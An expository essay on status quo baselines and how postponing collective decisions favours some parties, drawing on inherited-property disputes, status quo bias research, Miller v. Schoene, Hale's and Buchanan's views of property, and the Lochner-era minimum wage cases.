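# Status quo baselines and who gains when collective choices are postponed

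## What a baseline is and why not deciding has effects

In law, economics and political philosophy, a baseline is the state of affairs from which people measure gains, losses, harms or interventions. A status quo baseline uses the present state of affairs. The choice of baseline matters when a group postpones a collective decision, because the existing rules still apply in the meantime and those who do well under them usually continue to do so.

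In the early twentieth century, American lawyers known as legal realists argued that property and market income depend on legal rules and so cannot serve as a neutral starting point. The constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel later developed versions of that argument. The economist James Buchanan and the philosophers Robert Nozick and Jeremy Waldron each gave quite different reasons for sometimes respecting what people already have. The disagreement has practical consequences wherever delay is an option, from a 1928 dispute over cedar trees to 2026 proposals to slow AI development.

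### A house with three owners

Suppose two sisters and a brother inherit their mother's house in equal shares. The brother already lives there. The sisters want to sell, but he does not, and the three cannot agree on a price for him to buy them out. The house would rent for $2,400 a month, but he pays nothing.

A party's holdings are the property, income, legal rights, capabilities and office it now has. Each of the three heirs holds a one-third share, and the brother also has the use of the whole building. That makes him the incumbent, the party whose holdings are large relative to those of the others in the dispute. The family's failure to settle is a deferral, which means putting off a collective decision while some set of rules continues to apply. Here those rules are property law, which still determines who may live in the house, who must pay the taxes on it and whether the brother owes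 rent while the siblings argue.

Now one sister proposes that he pay $1,600 a month, the sisters' two-thirds share of the rental value. If the baseline is today's arrangement, she is asking for something new and he would lose $1,600 a month. But if the baseline is an arrangement in which each heir receives a third of the rental value, he has been getting $1,600 a month more than his share, and the payment only brings him back to it. The payment is the same in both cases, but the choice of baseline determines who is taking something from whom.

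Courts have to pick an answer. The general American rule, according to LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, is that a co-owner who lives alone in the property with the others' acquiescence owes them no rent. The occupant does owe rent after an "ouster", or shutting the others out. In the Tennessee Court of Appeals case *Janella L. McCants v. Jacinta L. McGavock, et al* (2018), for example, the trial judge had found that the one resident owner excluded three others and must pay them. A minority of American jurisdictions make the occupant pay even without an ouster. In France, as under the minority rule, an heir who occupies the property alone owes an indemnity in principle, according to Notaires du Grand Paris' *L'indivision successorale* (2012), a guide to inherited co-ownership. But the French justice ministry had narrowed this in 2009, in its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question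 écrite n° 56887*. It is not enough that the other owner moved out; he or she must have lost any possibility of using the home, for instance because someone changed the locks. So the same quarrel can leave the brother $1,600 a month ahead in one American state and level with his sisters in another.

The occupant does not always end up better off, even under the rule that favours him. In *Gapihan v Hemmings* (2012), a trial-level decision of the New York Supreme Court, a brother and sister each owned half of the family's apartment building in Brooklyn. Grace Gapihan sued in December 2005 for partition, in which a court divides or sells co-owned property. She said her brother, Thomas Hemmings, had taken over the building in 2004 and was prolonging the case while living there rent-free. He said she had abandoned the building and that he had to commute from California to look after it. The judge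 refused to charge him for living there, since each co-owner may use the whole property and owes the other nothing merely for living in it.

By then, however, the building had gone to auction. A third party had earlier offered $515,000 for it, but Gapihan insisted on a public sale, and in May 2011 she bought it herself for $355,000. Before fees and adjustments, her brother's half came to $177,500, which is $80,000 less than half the earlier offer. Free occupation may or may not have made up the difference.

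### Law, choice and injustice

People arguing about existing holdings often treat three claims as one: that law creates the holdings, that leaving them alone is a choice, and that this choice is unjust. Those who accept the first tend to accept the third as well, without noticing that it is a separate claim.

For the inherited house, the claim about law is plainly true. The brother lives there rent-free because a court will not make him pay, and a court in a neighbouring state might. The claim about choice is also true, at least for anyone with the power to change the arrangement. The sisters can sue, a judge can order a sale, and a legislature can rewrite the rent rule. If any of them does nothing, that inaction helps the brother to go on living there rent-free.

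It does not follow that they do wrong. Law also creates the sisters' one-third shares, and it would create any division that replaced the present one, including an equal one. If it were unjust to preserve a holding simply because law created it, preserving any division of the house would be unjust, and the argument would give no reason to prefer one division to another. Nor is it enough that leaving the brother in the house is a choice, because ordering a sale is a choice too. Showing injustice requires a further premise about what the heirs owe each other, and facts that bear on it. Perhaps the brother gave up a job to nurse their mother, and the sisters promised him five years in the house. Law would still create his position and leaving him there would still be a choice, but few people would call it unjust.

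The claims about law and choice do remove a defence. The brother cannot argue that the current arrangement should continue just because it exists, and a judge who leaves him there cannot say that the court stayed out of the dispute.

Sunstein's *The Partial Constitution* (1993) applies this thought to American constitutional law. It argues that government must have reasons for what it does, and needs them just as much when it leaves things alone. Sunstein therefore rejects what he calls status quo neutrality, which takes what people and groups now have, including their property, income and legal entitlements, as the baseline for decisions, and so treats respecting existing holdings as impartial and changing them as partisan. According to the summary in Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein had earlier argued that Supreme Court justices once mistook market ordering under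 the common law for part of nature.

Yet Sunstein does not conclude that existing property is unjust. In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a 1994 review of the book, the law professor Robert Bennett quotes a passage in which Sunstein warmly defends property. Sunstein writes that protecting present holdings creates expectations on which people can plan and invest, and that it secures "a degree of independence from the whim of the state" without which citizenship suffers. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with the attack on status quo neutrality. But the two seem compatible, because Sunstein asks for reasons in favour of existing holdings and then supplies some.

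Bennett's other complaint is that Sunstein never defines what counts as a reason and sometimes seems to follow existing practice without saying so. This one is harder to answer. Sunstein is bold about regulating broadcasters and cautious about newspapers, for instance, which is how American law already treated them. Bennett also asks whether one should weigh reasons measure by measure or all together. Each small inroad on property may look worthwhile on its own, even though together they destroy the security that justified protecting property at all. Delay raises the same difficulty. One more month in the house is a trivial favour to the brother, but the Brooklyn case took more than five years to reach an auction.

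### Preferring the status quo and profiting from it

People also stick with existing arrangements when they have nothing to gain by it. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked them to choose among four investments for an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some students read only that they had inherited money, while others read that a large part of it was already in one of the four investments and that taxes and fees on switching were insignificant. The share choosing municipal bonds was 32% when no investment was already in place, 47% when the money was already in the bonds, and 21% when it was already in another investment.

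That 47% is nine students out of 19, so it would be a mistake to lean on the single figure. The pattern recurred across most of the other questions, though, and the economists summarised it by fitting a line to the pooled answers:

- share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share under neutral wording
- share choosing an option when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share under neutral wording

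If two options would split opinion evenly under neutral wording, making one of them the status quo shifts the split to about 59% to 41% in its favor. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with an election between an incumbent and a challenger, which they meant as a metaphor and not as an explanation of real elections.

The finding has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues put two of the original questions to 311 online participants and four to another 316. They found the effect again for a safety budget, investments and a choice of jobs, but little sign of it for the colour of a new car. They suggest this is because changing the colour costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive, whereas someone offered a new job can imagine moving costs and unpleasant colleagues that the question does not mention. If so, some of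 what looks like bias is ordinary caution about such risks.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a test for status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The test applies to anything that could be increased or decreased. If someone thinks that a change in either direction would have bad consequences overall, they owe an explanation of why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most points on a scale are not local peaks, so it would be something of a coincidence if the present level were one.

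Bostrom and Ord use the example of a safe method of raising human intelligence. Many people expect bad results from it, but hardly anyone would want to lower intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that a person can sometimes justify keeping the status quo. The difficulty of switching may exceed the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.

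Bostrom and Ord add a second test to account for the drawbacks of switching itself. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to dull everyone's mind, and a permanent enhancement would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would take the enhancement. Years later the chemical is about to clear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before it arrived. Nobody would poison the water to prevent that, so Bostrom and Ord argue that the higher level of intelligence was worth having all along.

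Applying the reversal test to the brother in the inherited house means asking whether he would object to a change in either direction. He pays nothing now and objects to paying more, but he would be delighted if his sisters paid him $500 a month to stay. He has no attachment to the present arrangement as such, and simply does better the less he pays. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for judgments about what is good overall, and it doesn't reveal a bias in a person who correctly sees that waiting suits him.

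The prospect of delay can shift money even when everyone reasons perfectly. Baucells and Lippman (2001), in *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied*, model a property in which one person owns nearly all of it and another owns a small share that carries the legal right to block a sale. The majority owner can go to court for a partition, which takes time and costs money. Both know this, so they settle at once, and the majority owner pays the minority owner not to block the sale. The size of the payment depends on the value of the property, the discount rate (how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today) and the time a court would take.

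A calculation cruder than their model gives an idea of the amounts. Take a building worth $600,000 that earns nothing until someone sells it, a discount rate of 5% a year and a three-year wait for a ruling. A sale in three years is worth about $518,000 today, so settling now saves roughly $82,000. If the two owners split the saving equally, the small owner gets about $41,000. With a six-year wait, the payment rises to about $76,000. The prospect of delay is enough to change the fallback, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, so the small owner gains even though no delay has occurred and no one has made a mistake. That the gain goes to the person with the smaller holdings is a reason not to assume that incumbents always win from waiting.

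A distributive bias is a systematic tendency for a rule or a delay to leave some parties better off relative to others. It can exist alongside status quo bias, and the sisters may well put off suing out of habit or dread. But the two biases need different remedies. A family that keeps an old arrangement out of habit may only need to reconsider its options. If the problem is that the brother gains $1,600 from every month of argument, clear thinking will not remove it, but charging him rent during the dispute would. The family could then take as long as it liked to decide.

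### Four questions about any delay

Disputes over postponement are easier to follow with four questions kept apart. The Brooklyn building supplies an answer to each.

1. **Which rules apply while the decision waits?** In Brooklyn, each co-owner could use the whole building without paying the other, and neither could force a sale without going through the court.

2. **Who gains, and relative to whom?** The brother gained relative to his sister for as long as he had the use of the building and she did not. She gained at the end, when she bought at a price well below the earlier offer.

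3. **Compared with what alternative?** Against a rule that charged occupants rent, he did well out of the delay. Against a sale at $515,000, he received $80,000 less for his half. Both comparisons are correct, and someone who says only that he "benefited from the delay" has not yet said which one they mean.

4. **Does anything justify the gain?** He told the court that he had maintained the building for eight years, which might have justified a good deal if he had proved it, but the judge found his claims inadequately demonstrated. There are also general arguments for favouring the occupant. Rich (2022), in *How Judicial Accounting Law Fails Occupying Cotenants*, wants state legislatures to give co-owners who live in their homes more protection against partition suits from relatives who live elsewhere. That argument is stronger for someone who would lose an only home than for someone who,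 like Hemmings by his own account, lived in California.

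## Cedar trees and apple orchards: Miller v. Schoene, 1928

In Virginia before the First World War, a fungus called cedar rust caused a dispute between neighbouring landowners. The rust spends part of its two-year life cycle on red cedars and the rest on apple trees. On cedars it forms galls between the size of a marble and a golf ball, which do the tree little harm. The galls release spores that blow onto apple trees, where the rust spoils the leaves and fruit and can eventually kill the tree. The rust cannot pass from apple to apple or from cedar to cedar, so removing either species from the area stops it.

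In *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (2004), the economist William Fischel traced how Virginia came to remove the cedars. Scientists worked out the fungus's life cycle in 1888, but bad outbreaks came only once or twice a decade, and growers did little until a severe one hit the Shenandoah Valley in 1912. The board of the state horticultural society then drafted a bill, which a legislator who grew apples introduced and which passed 88–0 in 1914. In districts that adopted the law, ten landowners could ask the state entomologist to inspect the area. If he found that cedars within two miles of an orchard threatened it, he could order their owners to cut them down.

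One of the 88 votes came from Dr Casper Otto Miller, who later fought the law up to the Supreme Court. Miller, his mother and his sister had about 200 large cedars, which formed a windbreak and ornamental hedge along their drive. The entomologist, W. J. Schoene, ordered the family to fell them. A Virginia court allowed $100 for the work and let the family keep the wood, but gave them nothing for the loss in the property's value, which the Millers put at $5,000 to $7,000.

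The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone noted that Virginians had invested many millions of dollars in orchards, which employed a large part of the population, while cedars had little commercial value. Where the two grew dangerously close together, the state had to choose between them. Doing nothing and letting the rust damage the orchards would have been "none the less a choice". Stone held that a legislature in that position may destroy one class of property to save another that it judges more valuable to the public.

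### Who was harming whom

The Millers saw the law as an attack on their trees, while the growers thought it protected their orchards from the trees, because the two sides used different baselines. Red cedars are native to Virginia, whereas European colonists brought the eating apple, and the rust became a serious problem only when growers planted large orchards in the late nineteenth century. Some of the popular varieties were especially vulnerable. The growers had brought the trouble on themselves if the baseline is the landscape before the orchards, but the cedars were doing the damage if the baseline is a healthy orchard in 1911.

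Until 1914 a landowner could keep cedars even if they harmed the apples next door, so waiting favoured the cedar owners. The growers had far more money at stake and enough influence to write their own bill, so the cedar owners were not incumbents in the ordinary sense. The Millers' trees stood until the spring of 1929. Growers could lose a lot by waiting. Cedar rust accounted for 53% of the apples Virginia lost to disease in 1918, according to a report to the horticultural society.

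Stone's remark about choice applies only when a legislature knows about a problem and has the power to act on it. Before 1888 nobody knew that the rust on apples came from cedars, so a legislature that left the cedars alone in 1880 was not choosing anything. By 1914 it had both the knowledge and the power, so leaving the cedars alone would have been as much a decision as cutting them down.

Fischel argues that the decision was not difficult. Earlier conflicts over similar fungi, which damaged wheat and white pine, had been settled in favor of the more commercially valuable plant, and most people took it for granted that they should be. Fischel thinks Stone's only mistake was to suppose that Virginia could really have chosen the cedars. He seems right about what Virginia would do, but the state still made a choice, and market value is an odd measure of a hedge that nobody grew to sell. In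 Shepherdstown, West Virginia, which had a nearly identical law, residents fought the felling in the legislature, in the courts and where the trees stood. They also complained that cutting their cedars did the orchards little good, because there were plenty more just across the Potomac in Maryland, where the law did not apply.

Whether the cedars should be cut down is also a separate question from who should pay. The 1914 act originally set up a compensation fund, to be financed by a special tax on apple trees. The growers came to fear that landowners would drain the fund with claims for cedars that were worth more as timber than standing, and began to resist paying for lost property value. Virginia's highest court sided with the growers by reading the damages clause narrowly. Stone therefore left out an option when he described a choice between saving the cedars and saving the apples, since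 the state could have cut down the cedars and compensated their owners.

Fischel defends the refusal to pay. West Virginia's courts did allow compensation for lost property value, but the awards were so small that calculating them would have cost far more than the awards themselves. This argument is good for wild cedars in a fence row but weaker for the Millers, whose claimed loss was 50 to 70 times what they received.

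### Hale and Cohen on property as power

Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia, had already made a more general version of Stone's point. Hale began teaching at Columbia's law school in 1919 at the invitation of Stone, then its dean, according to the economist Warren Samuels in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases* (1973).

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) answered Thomas Nixon Carver, an economist who wanted government to prevent private compulsion but otherwise leave most of the economy alone. Carver held that when government protects property, it merely stops other people from using force against the owner. Hale replied that it does much more, since the law also forbids quietly walking off with someone else's peanuts, which involves no force against anyone.

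The owner can lift that prohibition and charge for doing so. A customer pays five cents for permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. Property law forbids a worker with no money to eat any food that exists unless its owner agrees, even though no law forbids eating in general. He cannot grow his own food, because other people own the land, and he cannot make enough goods to live on without machinery that other people also own. So he has to work for one of the owners, on terms that the owner will accept.

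Hale thought the pressure ran in both directions. A factory owner needs workers and customers, who can withhold their labour and their cash. "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," Hale wrote. How much people earn depends on how much trouble they could cause by withholding what they have, and what they have depends heavily on the law. Property rules therefore affect incomes whether a legislature changes them or leaves them alone.

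Suppose, using invented figures, that a cedar hedge is worth $6,000 to its owner and costs the nearby orchards $20,000. If the owner has the right to keep it, the growers must pay him between $6,000 and $20,000 to cut it down, which leaves him up to $14,000 better off. If the growers have the right to fell it, he would have to offer them at least $20,000 to spare it, which is more than it is worth to him, so he loses $6,000. The hedge comes down either way. This result is known as the Coase theorem, after the economist Ronald Coase, and it holds only if bargaining is cheap and easy. But whether the owner gains or loses depends on who holds the right.

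The Harvard law professor Duncan Kennedy, in *The Stakes of Law, or Hale and Foucault!* (1991), extends the argument to things the law permits. In most American jurisdictions a developer may block a neighbour's light without paying compensation. Kennedy counts that permission as a legal rule, since lawmakers could have given the neighbour a claim and did not. But he accepts that replacing one rule with another sometimes makes little difference to who gets what. Hale's reasoning shows that legal rules affect incomes, but not how much any particular rule matters.

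Hale also did not think he had shown that property was wrong. "To call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it," he wrote. He conceded that some inequality encourages useful production, and that removing some of the other inequality might cause serious disruption.

The philosopher Morris Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, reached a similar view from legal history. Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. A feudal baron had both, because owning land gave him the right to hold a court and to decide whom his wards married. Cohen argued that modern owners also have some of each. A property right is a right to exclude others, and anyone who can exclude people from what they need can get them to do things in return for access.

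Cohen's account also explains why the length of a delay matters. When a court allows a gas company a 6% return on its investment, it protects the company's existing pipes and also assigns the company a share of what society will produce in future. Cohen describes such owners as having a power to "tax the future social product". If a legislature leaves the rules of ownership alone for ten years, the owners receive ten more years of this income. An owner who reinvested a 6% return throughout would finish with 79% more capital.

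Like Hale, Cohen did not conclude that property should be abolished. He compared it to government, which people need in some form, though some forms are better than others. He also thought long possession creates expectations that it would be cruel to disappoint. Even if a family's ancestor stole its land in the days of William the Conqueror, taking it now from descendants who hold it in good faith would make everyone insecure.

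Merrill objects in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience* that Cohen treats private property and state power as if more of one meant less of the other. People who want strong property rights often want plenty of help from the state, particularly against strangers. The apple growers, for example, protected their orchards by asking for an official with the power to order their neighbours to cut down trees.

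### Samuels and Buchanan argue over the case

Economists began to dispute the case in 1971. In *Interrelations between Legal and Economic Processes*, Samuels (1971) used it to argue that a government faced with incompatible interests cannot avoid taking a side. *Whose State and Whose Economy?*, Petach's history of the exchange, quotes Samuels's summary that Virginia was "damned if it did and damned if it didn't". Samuels was more interested in whose interests the government would serve, and he said he was describing what governments do without endorsing it.

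James Buchanan thought this made state decisions look too natural. In *Politics, Property, and the Law* (1972), he started from the rights people already had. If the apples were worth more than the cedars, the growers could have paid the cedar owners to cut down the trees. Private bargaining might fail with so many growers, and the state might have to organise the deal, but Buchanan still wanted terms that everyone could accept, which meant compensating the cedar owners properly. He argued that if the state can always revise rights, nobody has a reason to arrange such trades.

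As Petach explains, Buchanan allowed that both groups might have accepted majority voting in the legislature in advance, knowing that they would sometimes lose, so his argument was not simply a plea for the Millers. If both groups had done so, the judges only had to ask whether the legislature had acted constitutionally, and they had no business comparing the value of apples and cedars. Miller's own vote for the 1914 act gives this suggestion some support, although he may have expected the compensation fund to pay him.

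Samuels replied that existing rights had come out of past struggles for power, and that requiring everyone's agreement "allows the privileged in the status quo to hold out". He also pointed out that neither acting nor doing nothing would have had unanimous support in the cedar case. This seems to me the decisive point against unanimity as a neutral rule, because the rule requires consent to change things but not to leave them as they are, even though the growers had never agreed to lose their fruit in every warm, wet spring.

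Buchanan set out his reasons more fully in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975, online at Econlib). "We start from here," he wrote, and he denied that this was a defence of present arrangements. He thought that almost everyone, himself included, would prefer other rules, but that the existing rules are the only ones in force, people have planned around them, and any proposal has to explain how to get from them to something better. Ernst (2026), in *Guerra-Pujol on Two Views of Miller v. Schoene*, reproduces the abstract of a recent paper on the exchange. The abstract's phrase "the sanctity of property rights" therefore makes Buchanan sound more attached to existing holdings than he was.

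He also explained why people with large holdings might agree to give some up. Suppose two people, A and B, would end up with 10 and 2 units of goods if they fought. They agree to disarm, which saves each 5 units, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later, A comes to believe a fight would leave them with 6 each. A's 15 units no longer look safe, so A may accept a new division of 13 to 9 in return for greater security.

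Both people consent to the new division, but A is willing to offer it because B would now do better in a fight. If B had stayed weak, A would have had no such reason to give up anything, however unfair the original split. The new deal still leaves them unequal. If they started afresh from 6 units each and again saved 5 apiece, both would have 11. Buchanan's method can produce reform without force, but people with little power to disrupt the status quo may wait a long time for it.

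It can also be expensive for reformers. As the economist Peter Boettke explained in Liberty Matters (2013), an online discussion series, a reformer who follows Buchanan must apply the principle of compensation fully, even when the status quo favours one group. The cedar law shows how hard that can be. Growers usually persuaded their neighbours to let the trees be cut, and did the cutting themselves or paid for it. The original compensation fund was close to what Buchanan wanted, but the growers abandoned it when they feared many opportunistic claims.

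In the right weather, a few infected cedars as far as three miles upwind could badly damage an orchard, so a grower might need the agreement of every cedar owner in the area. The last owner to agree could then demand most of the benefit, much as the small owner in Baucells and Lippman's model could charge for not blocking a sale. Voting rules that require broad agreement create a similar problem, as they later did for Oregon's school budgets.

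### Coercion and the right to refuse a kidney

Hale's argument has become popular again with left-wing legal scholars and conservatives who distrust the market. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher behind the newsletter Bleeding Heart Libertarian, argues that the argument proves too much. On Hale's account, property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude others from things they want or need. But the state also helps people exclude others from their own bodies, so someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who will die without it, which looks absurd.

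Hale would have difficulty answering that law creates property but not bodies, because his own essay says that the law neither creates nor destroys a worker's power to withhold labour, yet counts the use of that power as coercion. The law also protects bodies at least as firmly as it protects property.

His better reply is to accept the conclusion, since if "coercion" is a neutral description, refusing a kidney can be both coercive and entirely justified. The paper answers that the word then no longer works as a criticism. Hale held that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would not change the amount of constraint that government helps to enforce. If all economic systems are equally coercive, nobody can object to one of them for being coercive. People who cite Hale to condemn capitalism are therefore drawing a conclusion that his argument can't support.

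The paper is just as critical of libertarians who say that voluntary exchange cannot be coercive. They define coercion as a violation of rights, so they must decide which property rights are legitimate before they can call a sale voluntary. They therefore cannot defend those rights by pointing out that the sale was voluntary.

The paper proposes to replace both views by treating coercion as a matter of fact and then asking how serious each instance is. Seriousness depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. A worker in a town with a single employer, who must accept dangerous conditions or go hungry, is coerced much more seriously than one who has unemployment insurance and can choose among many employers.

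This improves on Hale's use of the word, but it doesn't refute his claim about incomes. Who gets a kidney depends on a law that lets people refuse to give one, even though that law has an excellent justification. Sunstein later applied the realists' argument to court rulings on minimum wages, and he needed to claim only that law shapes market outcomes, not that markets are coercive.

The order to fell the Millers' hedge was fairly mild by the paper's three tests. They lost an ornament and a windbreak, not a livelihood, and they could have replanted with a species that does not carry the rust. But even a mild burden is still a loss, and the growers who gained from the felling could have compensated them.

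## Minimum wages in the US Supreme Court, 1905 to 1937

In 1923, the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage that Congress had set for women in Washington, D.C. It overruled that decision in 1937. Sunstein drew much of his account of status quo neutrality from these two cases and a 1905 decision on bakers' working hours.

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on Congress. By 1905 the Court had read "liberty" to include liberty of contract, the freedom to make agreements, including those to work. States also had the police power, a loosely defined authority to protect health, safety, morals and the general welfare. When a law restricted contracts, judges had to decide whether the police power covered it.

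### Ten hours in a bakery

Paul Kens's *Lochner v. New York: Tradition or Change in Constitutional Law?* (2005) describes New York's city bakeries in the 1890s as small businesses in tenement cellars with dirt floors and open sewers, where workers typically slept on the tables they used for rolling dough. A hundred-hour week was not unusual. The Bakeshop Act of 1895 required better drains, floors and sleeping quarters, and it limited work to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Both houses passed it unanimously, and did so again after the governor's legal secretary queried the wording of the hours limit, so the legislators understood the limit when they voted for it.

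Bakers usually earned a fixed sum per day, perhaps $2, however long they worked. Someone who worked 100 hours over six days at that rate earned $12, or 12 cents an hour. If the daily rate stayed the same, a sixty-hour weekly limit would raise hourly pay to 20 cents. A limit on hours could therefore move money from employers to workers without setting wages.

In 1902 a county court fined Joseph Lochner, the owner of a small bakery in Utica, $50 for letting an employee work more than sixty hours in a week. Two New York appeals courts upheld the conviction, 3–2 and 4–3, and the Supreme Court overturned it, 5–4. Across the three appeals, 11 of the 21 judges thought the law was valid.

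Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), accepted the sanitary rules but rejected the limit on bakers' hours. He held that it could not be justified as a labour law, because bakers could look after themselves as well as other men and were "in no sense wards of the State", or as a health law, because baking was not especially unhealthy. If a slight risk were enough, he wrote, a legislature could limit the hours of bank clerks because they worked in badly lit offices.

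Peckham treated whatever hours a baker and his employer agreed on as normal, and required the state to justify any departure from them. Justice John Marshall Harlan, in dissent, put the burden on the law's challengers. He would have upheld the law unless it plainly exceeded the state's power, and he quoted medical writers on how flour dust and night work harmed bakers.

The Court did not follow Peckham's view closely. It had already upheld an eight-hour day for Utah miners in 1898, and in 1917 it upheld a ten-hour day for factory workers in Oregon. According to an encyclopedia article on *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, informed observers concluded that the Oregon decision had implicitly overruled *Lochner*.

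### The elevator operator

*Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923) was a challenge to minimum wages for women in Washington, D.C. Congress had created a board in 1918 to set wages high enough to keep the women in good health and "protect their morals". The board ordered $16.50 a week for women who served food, $15.50 in printing and $15 in laundries. A children's hospital sued, and so did a 21-year-old elevator operator who had earned $35 a month and two meals a day at a hotel. She said that she liked the job and could find nothing better, and that the hotel had let her go because of the board's order.

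In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that freedom of contract was "the general rule and restraint the exception". The exceptions he reviewed included laws for businesses with a special public role, rules about how and when to pay wages, limits on hours in harmful work, and a railroad law that set wages for a limited period when the companies and workers could not agree. He concluded that the District of Columbia's minimum wage law fitted none of them, because it forbade a wage that the employer and worker had agreed on.

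Sutherland said that limits on hours were different because they left the parties free to adjust wages. Chief Justice William Howard Taft replied in dissent that one was "the multiplier and the other the multiplicand". The bakers' pay suggests that Taft was right, since a rule about either hours or wages can change what an hour of work earns.

Sutherland measured the minimum wage against the fair value of the work. He considered anything above that a "compulsory exaction from the employer", who in his view had not caused the woman's poverty and had relieved it by paying her. He compared the employer to a grocer, whose customer is entitled to a dollar's worth of food for a dollar but cannot demand more just because she needs it.

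He was willing to concede that every worker had an ethical right to a living wage, but he wrote that the burden of relieving her poverty, if it belonged to anyone, belonged to society as a whole. He also thought it wrong to restrict women's contracts when the law would not restrict men's, especially now that women could vote.

### The missing $2.50

Elsie Parrish was a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, where the legal minimum for women in her job was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. According to EBSCO's account of the case, she earned 25 cents an hour, or $12 for a week of that length. After the hotel discharged her in 1935, she and her husband sued for the difference.

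In *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), the Court upheld Washington's minimum wage law for women and overruled *Adkins*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects liberty but does not mention freedom of contract, and that liberty is always subject to reasonable regulation in the interests of the community. He reasoned that the legislature could consider women's low pay, which was the lowest of any workers, and their weak bargaining power. He also held that the legislature had the right to decide on a minimum wage even if the wisdom of the policy was debatable.

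Hughes then added a consideration he called compelling. If wages do not cover workers' living costs, taxpayers will have to make up the difference. The community, he wrote, need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

This turned Sutherland's argument around. If $12 is the fair value of a week of Parrish's work, the law takes $2.50 a week from the hotel and gives it to her. But if the starting point is the $14.50 a week she needs to live on, a hotel that pays her $12 leaves the public to pay the other $2.50 of what it costs to keep her fit for work. Sutherland and Hughes agreed that society would have to support a worker who could not live on her wages. Sutherland thought society should bear that burden, while Hughes thought it should fall first on the employer.

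Hughes's description also has a weakness. If the hotel would rather do without a chambermaid than pay $14.50, the public may have to provide the whole $14.50, so the $12 job saves taxpayers money compared with unemployment. Sutherland made this point about relieving poverty, and the elevator operator who lost her job illustrates the risk. Hughes also had no figures for Washington. He relied on the general demand for public relief during the Depression, and nobody had shown that Parrish herself received any. Calling the low wage a "subsidy" is fair only if one already thinks an employer should cover a worker's living costs.

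The Court had postponed deciding whether to overrule *Adkins* once before. In *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo* (1936), New York defended its minimum wage law by arguing that it differed from the one in *Adkins*. Because the state did not ask the Court to overrule *Adkins*, the majority declined to reconsider that case and struck down the New York law. Employers in New York could go on paying low wages in the meantime.

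Parrish was luckier, because her state's law had been in force since 1913 and its highest court had already upheld it twice. She won and recovered the pay she had missed. A hotel in Washington had plenty of warning that the state's courts disagreed with the US Supreme Court, although an employer might reasonably say that it had relied on the Supreme Court's ruling.

### Sunstein's reading

Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy*, a 1987 law review article, that the Court's mistake lay in what the judges took for granted. He developed this interpretation in *The Partial Constitution*. Many lawyers thought the mistake was instead judicial activism, meaning that judges overrode elected legislatures.

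On his account, the justices wanted government to be neutral between employers and workers, and they judged neutrality against the common law, the body of judge-made rules on property, contracts and injuries. They regarded the market wage under those rules as what would exist if government did nothing, much as taxpayers may think of pretax income as what they had before government got involved. They therefore saw a minimum wage as taking the workers' side and the absence of one as neutral.

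Sunstein's objection draws on Hale's point that property law already shapes what people earn. If government sets no minimum wage, property law determines a chambermaid's pay, and that is government action too.

According to Bennett, Sunstein's *The Partial Constitution* credits the New Deal with recognising that "ownership rights and the status quo were products of government". Sunstein thinks American law has only partly applied this lesson. For instance, courts tend to treat the property rights of broadcasters and publishers as the absence of regulation. He objects that those rights already determine who gets to speak, so a rule giving others access to the airwaves may increase free speech.

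### Bernstein's three objections

*Lochner's Legacy* was influential beyond universities. Bernstein reported that by 2003 four sitting Supreme Court justices had accepted its account of the period, but he argued that its three main historical claims were all wrong.

The first was that the justices thought the common law was part of nature. Their decisions make this hard to believe. In 1917 they upheld workers' compensation laws, which replaced the common-law rules on workplace injuries with a system of payments. Judges who thought the old rules were natural would presumably have objected. Bernstein's own explanation is partly compatible with Sunstein's, however. In a later exchange on a law blog, he attributed the Court's decisions mainly to a long tradition of natural rights, along with some suspicion of laws that favoured one class. A judge who believes in a natural right to make contracts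 may well regard the wages people agree to as a natural starting point, even if he knows that legislatures can change the common law.

Sunstein's second claim was that the Court set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth. Bernstein answers that the Court upheld the great majority of the reform laws it reviewed, including every limit on working hours except the one in *Lochner*. It also upheld openly redistributive laws, often unanimously. The justices relied on the same liberty-of-contract precedents in *Meyer v. Nebraska* and *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, two cases about schooling that did not involve redistribution.

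In *"De-habilitating" Lochner*, Bernstein was replying to the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar, who holds that the Court mainly objected to shifting wealth from employers to workers. Amar cites Peckham's remark that the bakers' law could not stand as a "labor law, pure and simple", and a 1915 decision in which the Court rejected attempts to level "inequalities of fortune". *Against Lochner* (2018) adds that the justices readily accepted bans on gambling and prostitution, so they can't have been defending free contract as such.

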